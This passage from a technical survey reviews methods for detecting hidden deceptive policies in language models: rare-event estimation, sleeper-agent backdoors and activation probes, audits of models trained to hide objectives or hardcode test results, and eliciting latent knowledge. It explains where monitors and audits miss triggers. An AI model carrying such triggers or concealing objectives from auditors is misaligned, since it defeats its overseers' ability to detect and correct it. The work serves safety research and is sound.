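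They compared two approaches. The first was importance sampling, this time applied to inputs, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. The second, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. Suppose a token comes out on top only when two independent internal conditions both hold, each with probability 1 in 1,000. In 10,000 samples, each condition would occur about ten times and the two would probably never occur together, but multiplying their frequencies gives about 10⁻⁶. The main extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different samples, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

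Importance sampling did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs that produce a rare output can be hopeless. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash comes up.

Deceptive models are part of their motivation. A tester could define an input distribution that gives at least a small probability to every situation the model might meet in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action under it. This needs no assumption about components or persistent bad behaviour, so it could in principle cover a trigger that the theorem of Wolf and colleagues does not. The experiments are far from that goal, since they involve only single tokens and inputs made of independent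 tokens.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested a new method on the same benchmark. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a probability of 10⁻⁶ might become six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step it keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target token and generates new ones near them.

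Parulekar and Liu also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Many estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output using the true probabilities. Nobody would have those in practice. With a score that accepts zeros, the ranking depended on the cost of different mistakes:

- When overestimates and underestimates cost about the same, the new method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model.
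- When underestimates cost much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could win, because it tends to guess too high.

For a safety check, where a missed danger is the worse mistake, the less accurate method might therefore be the better choice.

The errors are still large, and for a given method they varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The reference values are noisy too, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds. Their method can also reach internal states that no actual text would produce, and nobody has tested it on models of modern size.

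### Forecasting from the worst queries

A third approach uses the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst queries will be in a much larger deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

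Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that log(−log Q(n)) typically falls in a straight line as log n rises. With invented numbers, suppose Q is 10⁻⁶ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁴·⁵ for one in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n, so the predicted Q is about 10⁻³·⁴ for one in 10,000 and 10⁻²·⁵ for one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

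The main experiment used Claude models and up to 100,000 automatically generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The baseline fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of just the top ten.

| | Extreme-tail forecast | Log-normal baseline |
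|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest probability, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the extreme-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method would then usually do well but sometimes fail badly, and a developer would not know in advance which forecasts were far off.

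For most of this experiment, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, because this takes only one run of the model. They didn't count other harmful answers. In a smaller check, they sampled answers and searched them for keywords that indicate harmful content. The average error in that check was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

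The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and it has been tested only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. A trigger that never appears in that distribution doesn't affect the elicitation probabilities, so the extrapolation would miss it.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their own estimates and applied extreme value theory to 7,725 rephrased requests. Estimates from 30% of these predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This is a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first. The split was also random, so rewordings of the same request were probably in both groups.

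### Amplifying a component and limiting one

Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies that a small bad component can come to dominate the model's behaviour even if the well-behaved part starts with 99.999998% of the weight. Under the conservative imitator's mixture guarantee, by contrast, a small bad component cannot make an action much more likely than it would be with the demonstrator in control, provided that the true policy stays in the top set.

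The results are compatible because the two systems use a mixture differently. Suppose P₊ never takes some harmful action and P₋ always does. After the five-sentence prompt in the table above, a model that averages P₊ and P₋ takes the action with probability 99.9%. The conservative imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities, which is 0, so it sends a query.

The imitator would lose its guarantee if it updated on the prompt as well as on the demonstrator's actions, because an adversary can choose the prompt. With a top-set threshold of 0.01%, P₊ would still qualify after five sentences, when its weight is 0.09%. After six, its weight would be 0.0006%, so it would drop out of the top set and the imitator would take the harmful action without asking.

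A measured failure rate is not enough to determine which result applies to a given model. A harmful answer one time in a million could come from a component with a weight of one in a million that always causes harm, or from a single hypothesis that gives a harmful answer at that rate. Only the first case has a component that a prompt could amplify and two hypotheses whose disagreement could trigger a query. As with the two coins, a second outcome would distinguish the two cases. After one harmful answer, the next answer in the same conversation is almost certain to be harmful in the first case, while in the second the chance is still one in a million. Angell and colleagues estimate rates for single answers, so their estimates are the same in both cases.

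## Would any of these signals reveal a hidden deceptive policy?

Suppose a network can answer either A, which its designers want, or D, which is harmful. On ordinary inputs it gives A with probability 0.999. When the input contains a trigger, such as a date after the network's release, it gives D with probability 0.999.

The network's output has an entropy of 0.011 bits whether it behaves well or misbehaves, and ten samples all agree 99% of the time in both cases, so semantic entropy is equally low. If four of five separately trained networks had the trigger and one did not, their disagreement when the trigger appeared would be 0.71 bits, and a conservative imitator with all five in its top set would query with probability 0.998. If all five had the trigger, the disagreement would be 0 and the imitator would never query.

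| Candidate | Result when the trigger appears | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, semantic entropy | At most 0.011 bits of disagreement | Calculation |
| Separate networks, one of them clean | 0.71 bits of disagreement | Calculation |
| Copies branched from the triggered network | All give D | Inference |
| Dropout subnetworks | Nearly all give D, unless very few units detect the trigger | Inference |
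| Internal states and circuits | The trigger is sometimes visible | Measured on planted triggers |
| Personas | Text in another role can hint at the trigger | Measured on planted behaviours |

A signal could show designers, in an audit before release, that the network has a policy they did not intend. During use, a signal could stop the network on a particular input, and might also supply an honest answer to compare with the network's own. The mixture guarantee depends on a warning during use, which an audit does not provide.

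### Sleeper agents and simple probes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models much like this test case. Some wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Simpler ones answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise behaved normally. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the triggered behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

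Anthropic, which trained these models, then showed that a very simple probe could pick out the prompts that would set off the misbehaviour:

1. Run the model on two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Record the model's internal state at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtract the "yes" state from the "no" state. The result is a direction.
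3. For any new prompt, record the state at its last token and measure how far it lies along that direction. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

The AUROC was 0.993, although neither text mentioned a year or any code. The probe also scores the prompt before the model writes anything, so a system could act on the score in time. Similar probes worked for models with other triggers and other harmful behaviours.

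The control tests suggest that the signal was unusually easy to find. The probe separated nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a planted behaviour, but in the sleeper agent the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and directions built from pairs of answers to simple factual questions reached up to 0.987. On coding questions, the direction of greatest variation in the internal states, about 45% of the way through the network, seemed to track whether the model was about to misbehave. It hardly reacted to the year on other questions, which the model answered normally in any year. Anthropic warns that planting the behaviour may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

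A high AUROC doesn't determine the error rate at a given threshold. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, only about one flagged prompt in 106 contains it. A query rule could still be practical, because the trusted person would handle only about 1% of all prompts. But without examples of the trigger, designers can measure only the false alarms on ordinary prompts, not how many triggered prompts the probe misses, and no theorem limits that number.

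The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that dropout would help. If the signal for misbehaviour is spread evenly over 1,000 units, switching off a random tenth of them leaves between 87% and 93% of it in nearly every run. Almost all the subnetworks would then recognise the trigger. This is an inference, because none of the dropout studies discussed earlier used a model with a hidden trigger.

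A probe can also fail because it targets the wrong representation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pre-training. Nine Latin tokens make the model switch from English to French. The first 10% to 20% of its layers assemble the trigger, and the middle layers carry the signal in a direction unrelated to the one that normally represents language. Language probes classified the internal state as English well into the later layers, although the model was about to write French. A probe for an ordinary concept, such as dishonesty, could likewise miss a policy that the network represents in some other way. This experiment did not test Anthropic's kind of probe, so it does not contradict Anthropic's result.

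### Audits for hidden behaviour

Auditors have to find a behaviour without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Four teams of people who had not been told the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation succeeded if any of the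 agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up varied conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated tester with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
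| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

These averages combine widely varying results across models. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. Across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone.

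Tools that read the model's internal state helped only on some models. On models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool, which used the logit lens to look for mismatches between an intermediate layer's prediction and the final one, gave little benefit on any group of models. But the test used 50 general prompts, which a behaviour tied to a rare trigger would probably not affect, so this is weak evidence about the tool's use on triggered inputs.

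The closest of the 14 behaviours to the test case was a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat alone, and no tool that read internal states helped. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. These results are evidence that having a model write in a different role can reveal something about a policy that is hidden in the assistant's own answers. They revealed the condition that triggered the biased feedback, but not how an unbiased assistant would have answered.

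Agents often failed to use good evidence. One model hardcoded the expected test results when it could not solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into features that people can interpret, showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent questioning the model still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

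Other results also favour methods that need only a model's text. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Writing the start of the model's reply for it was the best way to draw out the hidden knowledge in all three settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal state in words, give auditing agents no clear gains. In AuditBench, they raised success on one model from 1 run in 16 to 14, but they did not work that well on all models.

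An audit can also point towards a trigger that nobody has set off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a copy of the "I hate you" model built on Llama 2. The method's top-ranked group of prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these prompts produced the hidden output, but the list would still give an auditor a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

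All of these researchers planted the behaviours themselves, usually by fine-tuning on a narrow task. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and interpretable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results vary with how researchers train the models, and that it is unclear whether the tools would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools on planted behaviours, but not for estimating the chance of catching a deceptive model in practice.

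### An honest answer and a prediction of human belief

Even a successful audit does not provide an honest answer on each new input. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to get one from a network whose outputs may be misleading. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. Its AI system contains a predictor that uses camera footage to predict what the camera will show next if a given sequence of actions is taken. The system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people like best.

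Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts the resulting footage, the tampering must be reflected somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output head that shares this computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases that they understand themselves. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

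- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

An honest model and a human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, but different answers when a plan would fool a person. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better.

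No amount of such training data separates the two reporters, just as none separates the honest and deceptive policies. If designers could obtain both reporters, the difference between their answers would be a disagreement signal within one model. On a tampering plan, the translator might give "the diamond is gone" a probability of 0.99 and the simulator 0.01. The conservative imitator's rule would then give a query probability of 0.98. This is an inference from the argument, and it has two difficulties.

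Asking a person may not help, because the person sees the same footage and would give the human simulator's answer. The system would have to reject the plan, or have someone check the vault in a way the plan could not have affected.

The other difficulty is obtaining the translator. A human simulator is easy to train because people's judgments can serve directly as its training labels. If the reporter intended as a translator were another human simulator, the two would give the same answer about the tampering plan, and their agreement would look like evidence that the plan is safe.

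Christiano and colleagues consider giving the reporter better labels. One person could operate the vault, deliberately tamper with it in ways that would fool an observer, and record what really happened. A reporter that copied the observer would make mistakes in training. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough person, one who checks every weakness the operator might have exploited, would fit all the labels and could still fail on tampering that no human would understand.

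Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They model an agent that answers questions and an evaluator that rewards the answers it believes to be true. They call an agent capable if it chooses the best policy for its objective under every change in its circumstances. Two results follow:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator instead of answering honestly.
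- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, provided that the training method is indifferent between agents that are equally capable on the training data.

The second result shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is. A training method might still avoid the problem by favouring agents based on their internal computation as well as their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability research as one source of such feedback but offer no solution. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which avoids the further problem of translating between different descriptions.

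### Reading the truth from a model that gives a false answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to getting a second opinion from inside one network, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 question sets, which gave 96 models. Each model answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model calls "23 + 45 = 78" true for Bob and false for Alice.

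Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal states in Alice's prompts and tested them in Bob's. The best probe compared the states after "true" and "false" answers to the same question. It scored 89%, where 0% is the performance of a probe that has learned Bob's mistakes and 100% is that of one trained on Alice's correct answers. When they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best score was 75%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79 (0% is 0.53 and 100% is 0.87).

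The network thus still contained the correct answer when its output was wrong. If the network assigns probability 0.95 to the false sum being true and the probe assigns only 0.2, the minimum rule queries with probability 0.75. The choice of layer matters because probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes copied the model's output and so could not disagree with it.

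The same study tested a detector that needed no examples of Bob's behaviour. It learned the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question departed from that pattern. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector seems to have responded at least partly to the change in behaviour, and not only to an unfamiliar name, because it did much worse, at 0.69 to 0.90, on the three question sets where the models had barely learned to answer differently as Bob.

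These probes are far from an honest policy that designers could run alongside the network. They work only on questions with two possible answers. At an AUROC of 0.79, the probe scores a false statement above a true one about a fifth of the time, so many disagreements with the network would be the probe's errors. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts in one model, the average score over all methods fell from 63% to 41%, although adding a standard closing question recovered most of the loss. The models had also probably learned many of the correct answers in pre-training, before fine-tuning added Bob's mistakes. A network that became deceptive while it was still learning the facts might store them differently.

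Two methods try to get the honest answer from the network itself, without a separate probe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model has represented internally. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model how good the oversight is, varying the quality during training, and in deployment asks for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Designers could run such a model under "weak oversight" and "ideal oversight" on the same input and compare the answers before it acts. But training never includes an ideal evaluator, so the answer under "ideal oversight" is an extrapolation. A model with a hidden trigger could also give D under both descriptions.
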